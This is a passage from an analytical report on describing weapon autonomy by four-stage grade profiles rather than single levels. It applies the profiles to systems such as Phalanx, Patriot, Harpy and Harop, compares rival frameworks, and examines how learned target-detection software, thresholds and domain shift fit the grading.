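The grades are ordinal. D is more automated than C, but the step from C to D is not necessarily as large as the step from A to B. Williams and Scharre make the same point about simple numbered scales, where level 6 is not twice as autonomous as level 3.

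Averaging the grades in a profile requires assuming how far apart the grades are. Suppose one weapon has the profile D-A-A-A and another has B-B-B-B. If A to D stand for 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first weapon averages 1.75 and the second averages 2, so the second looks more automated. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 preserve the same order, but with them the first weapon averages 3.25 and the second still averages 2, so the first looks more automated.

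Two weapons can still be ranked if one has a grade at least as high at every stage and a higher grade at one or more. A Plover that needed the crew's approval before each dive would have the profile D-D-B-D, making it less automated than the D-D-C-D version. D-A-A-A and B-B-B-B can't be ranked this way, and a buyer who wants to rank them has to say which stage matters more for their purpose.

Some published schemes average scores across tasks. Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, a framework from a working group of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, breaks a mission into small tasks and scores each for mission complexity, environmental difficulty and human involvement. It then uses weighted averages to score larger tasks. These scores include the difficulty of the mission and its surroundings, which a stage profile leaves out, but they depend on the weights.

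Williams and Scharre also object to multi-dimensional scales in general, because the result depends on how the functions are divided and the number of combinations grows quickly. Four grades at each of four stages allow 256 profiles. That is too many to name individually, so profiles will probably not replace words like "semi-autonomous" in a treaty or a news report. They are more useful to people who test a weapon or compare two versions of it.

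### Other ways of dividing autonomy

In 2002, the Air Force Research Laboratory took on the problem of measuring autonomy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Its scale, by Clough, has eleven levels, from a remotely piloted vehicle at 0 to full autonomy at 10. Each level has separate descriptions for observing, orienting, deciding and acting, the four parts of a decision loop devised by Air Force colonel John Boyd.

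Clough's scale covers coping with faults and cooperating with other aircraft, which a stage profile ignores. An aircraft at level 3 can compensate for most control failures, and one at level 5 coordinates with others in real time. But the four descriptions at each level are meant to go together, and the Plover's abilities do not. It recognizes and chooses its own targets, an ability that first appears at level 8, but it cannot coordinate with another Plover and may not be able to handle a damaged wing.

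Boulanin and Verbruggen, of SIPRI, divide autonomy by what it helps a military system do: move, find and attack targets, gather intelligence, work with other systems and monitor its own condition. This covers far more than targeting. A drone that can take off, navigate and land by itself has a great deal of autonomy in mobility, but a stage profile would not show it if a person picks every target and guides every missile. Boulanin and Verbruggen recommend that diplomats look beyond targeting to collaborative operations such as swarms. Their "targeting" category is itself broad, so a grader would still have to separate finding an object from choosing to attack it.

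The Mitchell Institute's *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022) has a similar scheme for uncrewed aircraft, with levels from 1 to 5 and separate groups for basic flight, mission tasks and teamwork with other aircraft. The scheme puts managing sensors and releasing weapons in the same group, although these are at opposite ends of the targeting process.

Scharre and Horowitz reject a single set of levels and describe three independent dimensions: how the machine relates to its human controller, how complex the machine is, and what kind of task it performs. The decision column measures something close to the first, but a stage profile does not record complexity. An anti-vehicle mine with a pressure plate senses a weight, treats it as a vehicle and explodes, all without human input. By the grades above it is D-D-D-D, the same as a Plover without a radio link, although the mine contains a simple switch and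 the Plover contains software that compares signals with a library. An engineer would test them very differently. A stage profile also leaves out the seriousness of the task. Scharre and Horowitz compare a mine with a toaster, since both work by simple mechanical switches and neither needs further human input once somebody has activated it.

Lundgren and Wood, in a draft dated 3 November 2026, propose a fill-in-the-blank sentence instead of a scale. It describes machine-based weapon systems with "autonomy of level n" in "functions x, y, z" that can execute those functions "without contemporaneous human input" once activated. Users can add terms for whether the weapon targets people or objects, whether its designers meant it to be lethal, whether it can move and whether it works in a swarm. A stage profile includes none of these, though whether a weapon targets people or objects may matter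 more to a lawyer than any of the four grades.

Lundgren and Wood let users of the schema define "level n", so stage grades can serve as the levels. The Plover would then be described as an anti-materiel weapon system with autonomy of grade D in acquisition, analysis and action and grade C in decision selection. However, the schema has a single n for all the listed functions, so a weapon with different grades at different stages needs the "level n" phrase more than once. The wording "without contemporaneous human input" also does not distinguish a crew that has no way to cancel from one that could have cancelled and did nothing.

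## Whether profiles describe real weapons better than single levels

An invented weapon like the Plover is easy to grade because its inventor can settle every detail. For real weapons, outsiders must rely on brochures, handbooks and research, which rarely cover what a crew can see on its screens or how long it has to act. The profiles in this section are built from such descriptions, and no government or manufacturer has endorsed them. A question mark means another reader of the same descriptions could reasonably choose a neighboring letter.

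### Five cases

As before, people do the work at A, a machine helps at B, a machine does it but people can step in at C, and nobody can step in at D. Unless otherwise noted in the table, each grade covers the weapon, its launcher and everyone who can still stop the attack, in the period after activation.

| System and mode | Acquisition | Analysis | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic | D? | D? | C | C |
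| Phalanx, with approval | D? | D? | B | C |
| Patriot, automatic | D? | D? | C | C? |
| Patriot, with approval | D? | C? | B | C? |
| Harpy | D | D | D | D |
| Harop, supervised | B? | C | C? | C |
| Small drone, before lock-on | A | A | A | B |
| Small drone, locked on, radio working | B | C | none | C |
| Small drone, locked on, radio lost | D | D | none | D |
| Headquarters software and crewed aircraft, up to weapon release | D? | C? | B | B |

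Phalanx is a radar-directed gun used as a ship's last defense against missiles. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, it checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and whether its speed is within limits the crew can adjust. If several objects pass these checks, guns of this type usually engage the most imminent threat first. The checks assess an object's motion but don't identify it, and guns of this type rarely carry equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft.

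Phalanx gets a D for analysis because a missile flying at 300 meters a second covers the last three kilometers in ten seconds, which is hardly enough time for a person to check the computer's conclusion. That grade is uncertain because another of the ship's radars may give the crew an earlier warning. Phalanx gets a C for decisions when it fires by itself under supervision and a B when an operator has to approve. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume the automatic mode is standard for such guns but say information about actual practice is scarce. The gun gets a C for action because it aims and fires by itself and a person can stop it, although nobody can recall shells already in the air.

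Patriot launches guided interceptors from the ground and defends a much larger area. Its crew sees tracks that a computer has made from radar echoes, and public descriptions do not make clear whether the crew can recover what the computer discarded. Air-defense systems identify threats mainly by path and speed. Missile-defense systems often add a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A correct answer can establish that an aircraft is friendly, but one that doesn't answer is not necessarily hostile.

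An aircraft approaching from far away may give the crew time to compare its track with known flight paths, which is why analysis gets a C in the approval mode. A ballistic missile allows much less time. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the choice of mode depends on the kind of threat, how imminent it is and the operational circumstances, so the same battery could move between the two rows within hours. Neither row indicates whether the system identifies targets correctly, and Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

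The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that homes on radar transmissions, is the easiest to grade. It flies to a preset area, switches on its seeker and looks for radars. It may rank them by programmed rules, and if it cannot find its preferred targets, it is supposed to turn to secondary ones. Nobody takes part after launch, so it gets a D at every stage. Such autonomy was unusual in 2017, when Boulanin and Verbruggen found only four loitering weapons in service, all Israeli, that could find, track and attack targets without help after launch.

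One of them, the Harop, is an upgraded Harpy that also has a supervised mode. In this mode it searches with cameras, and the operator can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. Azerbaijan reportedly used this mode in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016 to hit six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers. Boulanin and Verbruggen call the mode "human-in-the-loop", which is also their term for an air-defense mode in which nothing launches until a person approves. They describe the Harop's operator as supervising and able to abort, which would be a C for decisions. If the operator also has to approve the target first, the grade should be B.

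The fourth case is a common design rather than a particular product. A pilot watches video from a small explosive drone, flies it toward a vehicle and marks the vehicle on the screen. Software then locks on, tracking the vehicle from frame to frame and steering the drone into it, even if a jammer has cut the radio link. Both sides in the war in Ukraine were using drones of this kind by 2025. Before lock-on, the pilot does nearly everything except keep the drone stable. After lock-on, the target has already been chosen, so decision selection has no grade. The pilot can still see the video and steer the drone away while the radio works, but nobody can steer it away once the radio fails.

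The drone can still hit the wrong object without making any decision. If the marked truck passes close to a similar one, the software may lose the first and follow the second, which is an error of analysis. A version designed to look for a new target after losing the old one would also get a D for decisions, and it would be a very different weapon even if it looked the same from the outside.

The last case is headquarters software that finds possible targets for strikes by crewed aircraft. The American targeting doctrine of April 2026 is not public, so this profile is based on an assumed arrangement. The software searches drone and satellite images, passes on only those that show possible targets, labels the objects and ranks them. An analyst can open an image and correct the label, and nothing further happens until an officer approves a target. The pilot then flies to the target and releases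 a bomb with help from a flight computer. If only the software is graded, the action stage gets no grade.

### What one level hides

Under the Pentagon's definitions, the small drone is semi-autonomous because its pilot picks the individual target. Patriot is arguably semi-autonomous too when an operator approves each engagement, and so is the bomb that the pilot drops. If each of the three destroyed the wrong object, investigators of the drone strike would want to know whether the tracker had jumped to another vehicle. For Patriot they would start with how the computer classified the track, and for the bomb they might start with the label that the headquarters software put on an image days before. Investigators couldn't tell where to look from the fact that all three weapons are semi-autonomous, but the profiles at least show which work a machine was doing when nobody could check it.

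For example, if each of four stages is graded from 1 (low) to 3 (high), there are 81 possible profiles (3 × 3 × 3 × 3) but only nine possible averages, so many different profiles share the same average.

| Average grade | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of profiles | 1 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 16 | 10 | 4 | 1 |

Nineteen profiles share the middle average of 2. One has a 2 at every stage, twelve have a single 1, a single 3 and two 2s, and the remaining six have two 1s and two 3s. In one of these six, (3,3,1,1), machines find and identify the objects and people choose and shoot. In another, (1,1,3,3), the roles are reversed.

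If all 81 profiles were equally likely, identifying one would take about 6.3 yes-or-no questions. Someone who knew the average would still need about 3.6, so the average supplies less than half of the information. With the four letters used for the real weapons, 44 of the 256 possible profiles would share the middle average if the letters were evenly spaced. Other ways of reducing a profile to one number also lose a lot of information. If the system's level is its highest grade at any stage, 65 of the 81 profiles come out as 3. If the level is the decision grade alone, each level covers 27 profiles.

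Single levels also make any two systems either ranked or tied, but many pairs have no natural order. If one profile ranks above another only when it is at least as high at every stage, only 1,215 of the 3,240 possible pairs of three-grade profiles (37.5 percent) can be ranked. For example, (3,3,1,1) and (1,1,3,3) can't be ranked because each is higher than the other at two stages.

Real weapons can be ranked against each other more often than this arithmetic suggests. Eight rows in the table of real systems have a grade at every stage, which makes 28 pairs. Twenty-four of those pairs can be ranked, and one pair is identical (Phalanx and Patriot in automatic mode). The other three can't be ranked, and all of them involve the Harop. If the Harop's operator has to approve each target, only one pair still can't be ranked. Eight hand-picked rows with many uncertain grades can't establish a general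 pattern. But a pattern is plausible, at least in air defense, because a weapon that has to fire within seconds also has to detect and identify objects within seconds, so high grades tend to occur together.

If that holds more widely, a single level would often put weapons in roughly the right order. The stronger reason to use a profile is that it shows which part of the work to examine. It also shows that the small drone goes from almost entirely manual to almost entirely automatic during one flight, so any single level would be wrong half of the time.

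### When a single level is enough

At either extreme, a single level gives as much information as a profile. The word "autonomous" describes the Harpy after launch as fully as its profile does, and a single label is also enough for a rifle with iron sights, at the other end of the scale. In the three-grade table, averages of 1 and 3 each fit only one profile.

A single level is also enough when two versions differ at only one stage. Phalanx's two modes have the same grades except for decisions, so a captain choosing between them can call them "automatic" and "with approval". Similarly, an official who only needs to know whether a weapon requires the Pentagon's special review should mainly ask whether it can select and engage targets without an operator, and the grade for acquisition would not change the answer.

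### What the profiles leave out

Phalanx and Patriot have the same profile in automatic mode, although Phalanx fires shells close to a ship and Patriot sends missiles far across the countryside. The Dual-Mode Brimstone, a British missile, gets a D at every stage, like the Harpy, when it searches an assigned area for armored vehicles without help from its operator. But the Harpy looks for radar transmissions, while Brimstone compares radar images with the shapes of vehicles and reportedly rejects cars, buses and buildings. The two weapons could make quite different mistakes, which their identical profiles don't show.

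Duration is missing too. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the Harpy NG, a newer version of the Harpy, can loiter for nine hours. Far more can change in its area in that time than during a missile's short flight.

The effect of the surroundings is clearest with Phalanx and its land-based relative, Centurion. The ship-mounted Phalanx can also fire at surface targets such as fast attack boats, but Centurion engages only incoming projectiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen think the main reason is the higher risk of hitting the wrong thing on land. They also found that automatic target recognition got much worse in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. Software has improved since 2017, so this effect may now be smaller, but a stage profile would not include it whatever its size.

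The grades for analysis and decisions partly account for time, because a C requires that people can step in before it is too late, but they do not show how much time people have. Rapier, a British air-defense missile, takes six seconds from detecting a target to launching. The Russian S-400 can reportedly engage more than 36 targets at once. If its crew had a minute to review 36 automatic engagements, they would have less than two seconds for each. A weapon that gave its crew a minute to review a single target would get the same C.

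In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) worry most about this kind of supervision. They catalogued 28 air-defense systems and studied four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that as machines took over more tasks, operators went from actively controlling the weapons to passively supervising them, and ended up with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". In their view, meaningful control requires that operators understand how the system reaches its conclusions, know enough about the situation, and can question the machine's choice as well as abort the attack.

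A stage profile covers the ability to abort and some of the ability to question, but not what the operators understand. Bode and Watts openly argue for a treaty, and they chose their four detailed cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can't show how often supervision works. Their criticism still applies to the C that Phalanx gets for decisions, because a crew that can abort but doesn't know when to do so gets the same C as a well-trained one.

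The note beside the profile can fill most of these omissions if it lists the surroundings and the review time as well as the target type, area and duration. Disagreement between analysts is harder to resolve. The profile for Patriot with approval has question marks at the acquisition, analysis and action stages. If each of the three grades has two plausible values, eight profiles fit the same public descriptions. Some disagreements are about what to grade rather than about the facts. A grader who went by who gives permission to fire, as Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo seem to have done for THAAD, would put Patriot with approval at A or B for action instead of C.

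Small disagreements also add up across four stages. If two analysts agreed 90 percent of the time at each stage, independently, they would produce the same complete profile only about 66 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A simple trial would give several analysts the same descriptions and compare their letters. Until someone runs such a trial, a published profile should include the reasons for each grade, so that readers can see where they would have chosen differently.

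### The dispute over discrete levels

Some researchers doubt that automation comes in levels at all. In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to the question. David Kaber, an engineer who had helped devise a well-known set of levels in 1999, wrote the opening article. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the criticisms he discussed, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome and that they address the wrong design question.

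Kaber (2019) wanted to keep levels but improve them. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, he explains that designers need descriptions of how people respond at each level. For example, he wanted the scale for self-driving cars to include the effects on the driver's performance, workload and awareness, both in normal driving and when something goes wrong. For Phalanx, the equivalent would be to record how often crews notice a wrong target in the ten seconds they have. That would make a C much more informative, though a navy would have to run the trials and be willing to publish the results.

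Christopher Miller's objection is more fundamental. According to the abstract on ScienceGate's *continuous analog* page, he argues that relationships between people and automation vary continuously and in many dimensions. Any set of levels groups different relationships together and treats them as alike. He says a single level misdescribes even an ordinary e-mail filter, including when it applies to just one stage of one component. Leaving out detail is useful when it exposes the relationships that matter, but Miller thinks researchers do not yet know enough to tell which details matter. They would need better models first and could then derive levels from them.

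An email filter could cause this trouble. Suppose it deletes some messages, moves others to a junk folder and marks a few as suspicious in the inbox. By the letters used here, the deletions get a D for acquisition, the junk folder a C and the markings a B. A drone's receiver could treat radar signals in the same three ways. The grading rules require recording the highest grade and naming the task behind it, so the receiver would get a D for discarding signals, whether it discarded one in a hundred or 99.

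Miller's objection is therefore strong for acquisition, where the share of data that people never see can take any value. It is weaker for decisions, because the line between B and C depends on whether the weapon fires when nobody responds, and it either does or doesn't. The pause before it fires can be any length, however, and the letter C doesn't show how long it is.

Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the approach he helped to create. He replies that researchers can answer some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying the "degree of automation" model in some respects and elaborating it in others. In Kaber's summary of the exchange, one reason for these changes is that people's responses do not always shift smoothly from one level to the next. That is a problem for a model that predicts a steady trade-off. It also gives some support to discrete grades, provided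 their boundaries fall where people's behavior changes, but nobody has shown that the boundaries between A, B, C and D do.

Mica Endsley, Kaber's co-author on the 1999 levels, also thought that levels were useful, but only as part of a larger model that includes display design and other influences on how well people oversee a machine. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, she treats the level of autonomy as one of several choices a designer makes. She also describes a conundrum: as automation becomes more extensive and more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice critical information and less able to take over. A stage profile doesn't record reliability, so if Endsley is right, making Patriot's software more reliable could make its crew worse at catching the remaining errors without changing any letter in the profile.

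Jamieson and Skraaning gave the harshest reply in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They see little evidence that levels predict how professionals perform in complex work. They cite a report for the U.S. aviation regulator about airlines that had trained pilots to use a fixed scale of automation levels. Several airlines dropped the scale after some experience, because pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in different combinations. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

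The airlines' experience counts against a single level and, if anything, in favor of separate grades. But Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that grading each stage is the solution. They warn that adding more hierarchies may produce a description of each unique arrangement instead of general predictions that would help designers. This is a serious objection to using profiles to forecast how a crew will perform. It matters less when the aim is only to describe who does what in a Patriot battery, because that requires an accurate description of a unique arrangement. In Kaber's summary, another critic in the special issue, Mary Cummings, likewise saw no use for levels in design "beyond system classification", and this report uses them for roughly that purpose.

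### The thirteen dimensions

*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (2021), a study for the U.S. Navy, starts from risk instead of the division of work. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, of the research organization CNA, examined what officials should consider before they hand a decision to a machine. They collected 565 possible sources of risk from hundreds of documents by both supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, phrased each one as a question, and sorted the questions into 13 dimensions.

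| Dimension | Aim | Does a stage profile cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard semantics and concepts | Everyone involved uses terms in the same way | No |
| Continuity of legal accountability | A human is legally accountable at all times | No |
| Degree of autonomy | People can adjust the system's autonomy as conditions change | Yes, with a profile for each mode |
| Necessity of autonomy | The military advantage justifies the added risk | No |
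| Command and control | People keep control, and the system can prevent unintended behavior | Partly |
| Protected persons and objects | The system can identify them and does not intentionally harm them unlawfully | No |
| Pre-operational audit logs | Records show where data, software and hardware came from | No |
| Operational audit logs | Records show what the system did in use | No |
| Human-machine teaming | People exercise judgment, especially over force | Partly |
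| Test and evaluation adequacy | Tests resemble the expected surroundings as far as practicable | No |
| Training and education | Everyone involved understands the system well enough | No |
| Mission duration and geographic extent | Time and distance do not invalidate earlier risk assessments | No |
| Civil and natural rights | Systems other than lethal weapons respect rights and limit bias | No |

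By this count, a stage profile covers one dimension and parts of two others. The study covers several things the profile omits. Duration and area form a separate dimension, testing includes the surroundings, and training includes the concern that operators do not understand their system.

The study has the opposite weakness. Its dimensions are checklist headings without grades, so they do not offer a quick way to compare two weapons or to see that the Harop's operator can intervene where the Harpy's cannot. Stumborg and colleagues want procurement officials to turn the questions into contract requirements that engineers can test, and commanders to go through them before a mission. A profile could help both groups decide where to begin. If analysis is graded D, for instance, the questions about identifying protected people and objects are urgent, since nobody will be able to correct a wrong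 label in time. But a commander planning a nine-hour Harpy NG flight also needs the dimension for duration and area, because a profile of four Ds would not prompt the commander to ask whether the airspace and the ground below will still match the plan in the last hour.

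## How to grade perception software that has been trained

Phalanx treats an object as a threat if it is getting closer, its predicted path ends at the ship, and its speed is within limits that the crew can adjust. Engineers wrote those rules. Most software that labels vehicles in drone video can't be described by rules this short. To make it, people mark the vehicles in a large set of pictures, and a training program adjusts millions of numbers until the output matches the marks. Detection or classification software whose behavior comes from training on data is called a learned perception component. The headquarters software in the earlier table got a C for analysis because an analyst can correct its labels in time. The software would get the same C whether one label in a hundred was wrong or one in three.

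### From pixels to a track

Suppose a drone films a road and its software has to report armored vehicles. The software first resizes each frame to fit its neural network, the part that training adjusts. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of detector on military images, all at 640 by 640 pixels. With three color values per pixel, that is about 1.2 million numbers per image. If the camera's frame is 1,920 pixels wide, resizing shrinks it to a third of its width, so a truck that was 30 pixels long is now 10.

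Next, the network computes features, each of which measures how strongly a pattern is present at some place in the image. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of color, and later ones to combinations such as a row of wheels. Nobody chooses these patterns. Training keeps whatever helps the network reproduce the labels, which may include a muddy track if most of the tanks in the training pictures stood on one.

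The network uses the features to compute boxes around candidate objects and, for each box, a score for each class of object. In the widely used YOLO ("You Only Look Once") detectors, one network produces the boxes and scores together. Many detectors then need a clean-up program to delete overlapping boxes, because the network may draw five around the same truck. That program can also delete the box around one of two trucks parked side by side. Finally, a threshold removes every box whose score is too low, and a tracker links the remaining boxes from frame to frame.

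| Step | Result | Stage | Grounds for another placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | A resized image | Acquisition | None |
| Learned features | Measures of edges, textures and shapes | Analysis | They organize raw data, which is acquisition |
| Candidate objects | Boxes around possible objects | Analysis | If the crew sees only the boxes, this is filtering, which is acquisition |
| Class scores | A number for each class in each box | Analysis | None within the four-stage model |
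| Threshold | The boxes with high enough scores | Analysis | It filters data, and it depends on how bad each kind of error is, as decisions do |
| Track | One object followed across frames | Acquisition and analysis | If a missile follows the track, a jump to another vehicle changes the target |

Where features are placed seldom matters in practice, because no crew works with them and a grader cannot observe them. The larger dispute is about the pipeline as a whole. The Red Cross reads "select" broadly, which makes most of these steps part of one of a weapon's critical functions. The four-stage model is closer to the Pentagon's narrower reading, because it puts identification under analysis.

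A tracker can remove some errors by requiring a box to appear in several frames in a row. If each frame independently had a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, an object would cause false alarms in two consecutive frames 0.04 percent of the time. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a bus that resembles a troop carrier in one frame will probably resemble it in the next.

### What a threshold assumes

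The best place for a threshold depends on how common targets are and how bad each kind of error is. Nowak (2011), in *Introduction to Detection Theory*, derives the threshold that makes the expected cost of errors as low as possible. The derivation needs five quantities:

- p is the probability that an object is a target before anyone has examined it. In practice, this is the share of objects in the area that are targets.
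- x is what the sensor measured.
- L(x) is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of measuring x if the object is a target, divided by the probability of measuring x if it is not.
- F is the cost of a false alarm, which means reporting an object that is not a target.
- M is the cost of a miss, which means failing to report a target.

Assume that correct outcomes cost nothing. Reporting an object then costs something only if it is not a target, and ignoring it costs something only if it is. For objects that produce the measurement x, reporting is the cheaper choice when

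M × p × P(x if target) > F × (1 − p) × P(x if not target)

Dividing both sides by M × p × P(x if not target) leaves the likelihood ratio on the left:

L(x) > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)

The left side depends on the image, and estimating it is analysis. The right side has two factors, neither of which comes from the image. The first describes the area, and the second is a judgment about harm, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens treat as the mark of a decision. Whoever sets a detector's threshold therefore makes part of a decision within the analysis stage, even if they only picked a number that gave good results in a test.

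If 2 percent of objects are targets and a false alarm is as bad as a miss, the software should report an object only if its appearance is at least 49 times as probable for a target as for anything else. If 20 percent are targets, this threshold falls to 4. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, the two thresholds rise to 490 and 40.

In an attack, even a correct outcome often has a cost, because hitting the right truck may injure people beside it. Nowak's general formula subtracts the cost of a correct report from the cost of a miss. If the harm to bystanders is half as bad as letting the truck go, the threshold doubles.

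The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens after the report. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) points out that a false identification can lead directly to a lethal attack by an autonomous weapon, whereas in a decision-support system it causes harm only if people act on it. An engineer who moves a detector from a headquarters computer into a missile should therefore reconsider the threshold, even though the software and the pictures are the same.

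A threshold that only controls which boxes an analyst sees can stay under analysis, as long as the profile records who set it and whether the crew can change it. If crossing the threshold makes the weapon dive, the threshold also belongs under decision selection, because it determines whether the weapon attacks.

### The same detector in two areas

Suppose a detector reports 95 percent of the targets it encounters and 2 percent of the other objects. It examines 1,000 objects in each of two areas.

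| | Area with 20 targets | Area with 200 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Other objects | 980 | 800 |
| Correct alerts | 19 | 190 |
| False alerts | 19.6 | 16 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 49% | 92% |

About half the alerts in the first area are wrong. The detector is no worse there, but it encounters far more objects that it can mistake for targets. Engineers call the share of objects that are targets the prevalence, and the share of alerts that are correct the precision. Both terms appear in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Neyman-Pearson testing. Signal detection* (2018). *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) describes the same effect in cars. Because collisions are so rare, even a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate can be wrong most of the times it sounds.

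If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, nobody in the first area should act on this detector's alerts without further checks. Following every alert would produce 1 miss and 19.6 false alarms, or 20.6 errors, while ignoring every alert would produce 20. In the second area, following every alert would produce 26 errors, while ignoring them all would produce 200.

A stricter threshold could help in the first area. If it lowered the hit rate to 80 percent and the false alarm rate to 0.2 percent, 89 percent of the alerts would be correct, but the detector would miss four targets instead of one. A unit that fears the missed targets might reasonably refuse the change.

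The automation grade is the same in both areas and at both thresholds. If the crew cannot check an alert in time, analysis gets a D in every case, even though half of the alerts are false in one case and only 8 percent are false in another.

### What the labels settle before deployment

Blanchard and Bruun describe autonomous weapons as working from pre-programmed target profiles. With a learned component, this is true of the list of classes, such as "tank, troop carrier, truck". But the sensed characteristics that lead to the output "tank" come from the pictures that people labeled as tanks, and an officer cannot learn those characteristics from the list.

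In the study by Liezenga and colleagues, a single label covers both military and civilian vehicles. They wanted to test detectors trained on civilian pictures, which rarely include tanks, so they used only two classes, "person" and "vehicle". Their test footage contained T-72 tanks, howitzers, cars and vans, all labeled as vehicles. For detectors trained on one public collection, they also counted bicycles, boats and airplanes as vehicles, and for another they counted ambulances and hot-air balloons. When they retrained the detectors on drone pictures of Chinese cities, they left out bicycles and motorcycles. A detector could score perfectly on their test without being able to tell an ambulance from a tank. They acknowledge that a person would have to assess the threat from each vehicle, and they did not intend these detectors for operational use.

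Labels also determine what counts as an error. In some of the test footage, the labeled box around a tank included its gun barrel, but the detector's box stopped at the hull. The boxes overlapped too little for a full match, which lowered the score. Liezenga and colleagues say this mismatch may not matter in an operation, where the main thing is that the detector found the vehicle.

People make these choices before activation, possibly far from the unit. Suppose a contractor's annotator labels every pickup truck with a covered bed as a military truck. Two years later, those labels could affect which vehicles a munition attacks, but no row of the stage profile includes the annotator. The class definitions therefore belong in the note beside the profile, with the area and the time limit. A label also describes only what an object looks like. Even a correct label of "T-72" does not show whether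 the crew has abandoned the tank, so part of target verification remains to be done.

### When conditions differ from the training pictures

A detector's performance usually falls when the pictures it receives differ from those it trained on, a problem called domain shift. Researchers often measure performance by average precision. Lowering a detector's confidence threshold lets it find more of the objects but also produces more false reports, and average precision summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds. A score of 100 means that the detector found every object before making any false report, but a score of 60 does not mean that it found 60 percent of them.

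Liezenga and colleagues tested detectors on 3,316 frames from 80 videos filmed in France and Norway. The footage is not public, so none of the detectors could have trained on it. The best detector scored 29.3 when its boxes had to overlap the labeled boxes by at least half (the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover). On a stricter measure, no detector scored above 10 for small objects (under about 32 by 32 pixels) filmed from the air. Every detector that had not been retrained scored at least 58 for people who appeared large in the picture.

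Retraining on the drone pictures from China raised the best detector's score from 18.7 to 25.8 on aerial footage but lowered it from 29.7 to 21.9 on ground footage. The comparison is imperfect because all the aerial videos came from France and all the ground videos came from Norway, partly in snow. The software was trained on civilian data, so the results do not show how well fielded military systems perform, but they do support the researchers' conclusion that military detectors still need military training data.

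Training on military pictures did not solve the problem in a second Dutch-led study. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. They could find web pictures of camouflaged vehicles for seven of the types. The detector scored 86.6 on ordinary pictures of those seven types and 56.8 on the camouflaged ones.

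The camouflaged vehicles were mostly close to the camera and clearly visible. According to Stein and colleagues, the main difficulty was telling similar types apart rather than finding a vehicle in the picture. So the software did well at information acquisition but failed at information analysis.

The researchers then used image-editing AI to add artificial camouflage to a quarter of the training pictures. The score on real camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, and the score on ordinary pictures did not fall. Covering parts of the training pictures with plain black bars instead raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 62.6. Almost half of the improvement may therefore have come from training on partly hidden vehicles rather than from the realism of the camouflage.

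The best method overall was not the best for every kind of camouflage. The average score for multi-spectral camouflage fell from 75.4 to 70.9, but results varied enough between training runs that the drop could be chance. That score rose to 79.8 after the researchers adjusted the image editor with 14 examples and used more edited pictures, but the score across all camouflage was then only 64.9. The test covered 303 camouflaged pictures and one kind of detector, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

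All these versions would get the same letters in a stage profile. An armed force could replace one version with another in a software update, making a weapon better at recognizing one group of vehicles and worse at recognizing another, without changing anyone's role. An enemy also has a reason to look for appearances that cause errors, so even careful peacetime tests probably overstate the software's accuracy.

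### Why a score may not be a probability

Detectors usually give scores between 0 and 1. A crew can read 0.9 as a 90 percent chance that the label is right only if the scores are calibrated, which means that about nine in ten of the objects scored 0.9 are what the label says. Training does not guarantee calibration, and average precision does not test it, because average precision depends only on the order of the scores. For example, squaring every score would turn 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.5 into 0.25. The order and the average precision would stay the same, but the old and new scores could not both be calibrated.

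For a calibrated score, the rule that minimizes expected harm simplifies to reporting the object if its score is above F / (F + M), where F is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from a miss. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.9. Stein and colleagues used a threshold of 0.35 when software drew boxes around the vehicles in their edited pictures. If those scores were calibrated, 0.35 would suit somebody who thinks a miss is nearly twice as bad as a false alarm. That is plausible for their purpose, since people inspected the boxes afterward and corrected mistakes, but it would be a strange choice for a weapon that attacks whatever is in the box.

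Even a calibrated score becomes wrong when the share of targets changes. Suppose engineers calibrated a detector where one object in five was a target, and a score of 0.9 was accurate there. The odds that such an object was a target were 9 to 1. The unit then moves to a place where one object in 50 is a target. The odds before looking fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 49, a factor of about 12, so the odds for an object with a score of 0.9 fall to roughly 0.73 to 1. The real probability is about 42 percent, but the screen still displays 0.9. (This assumes that targets and other objects look the same in both places. If they do not, the error could be larger or smaller.)

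Engineers can recalibrate the scores with labeled examples from the new area. Early in a war, they may have few or none.

### Software trained from sensor to action

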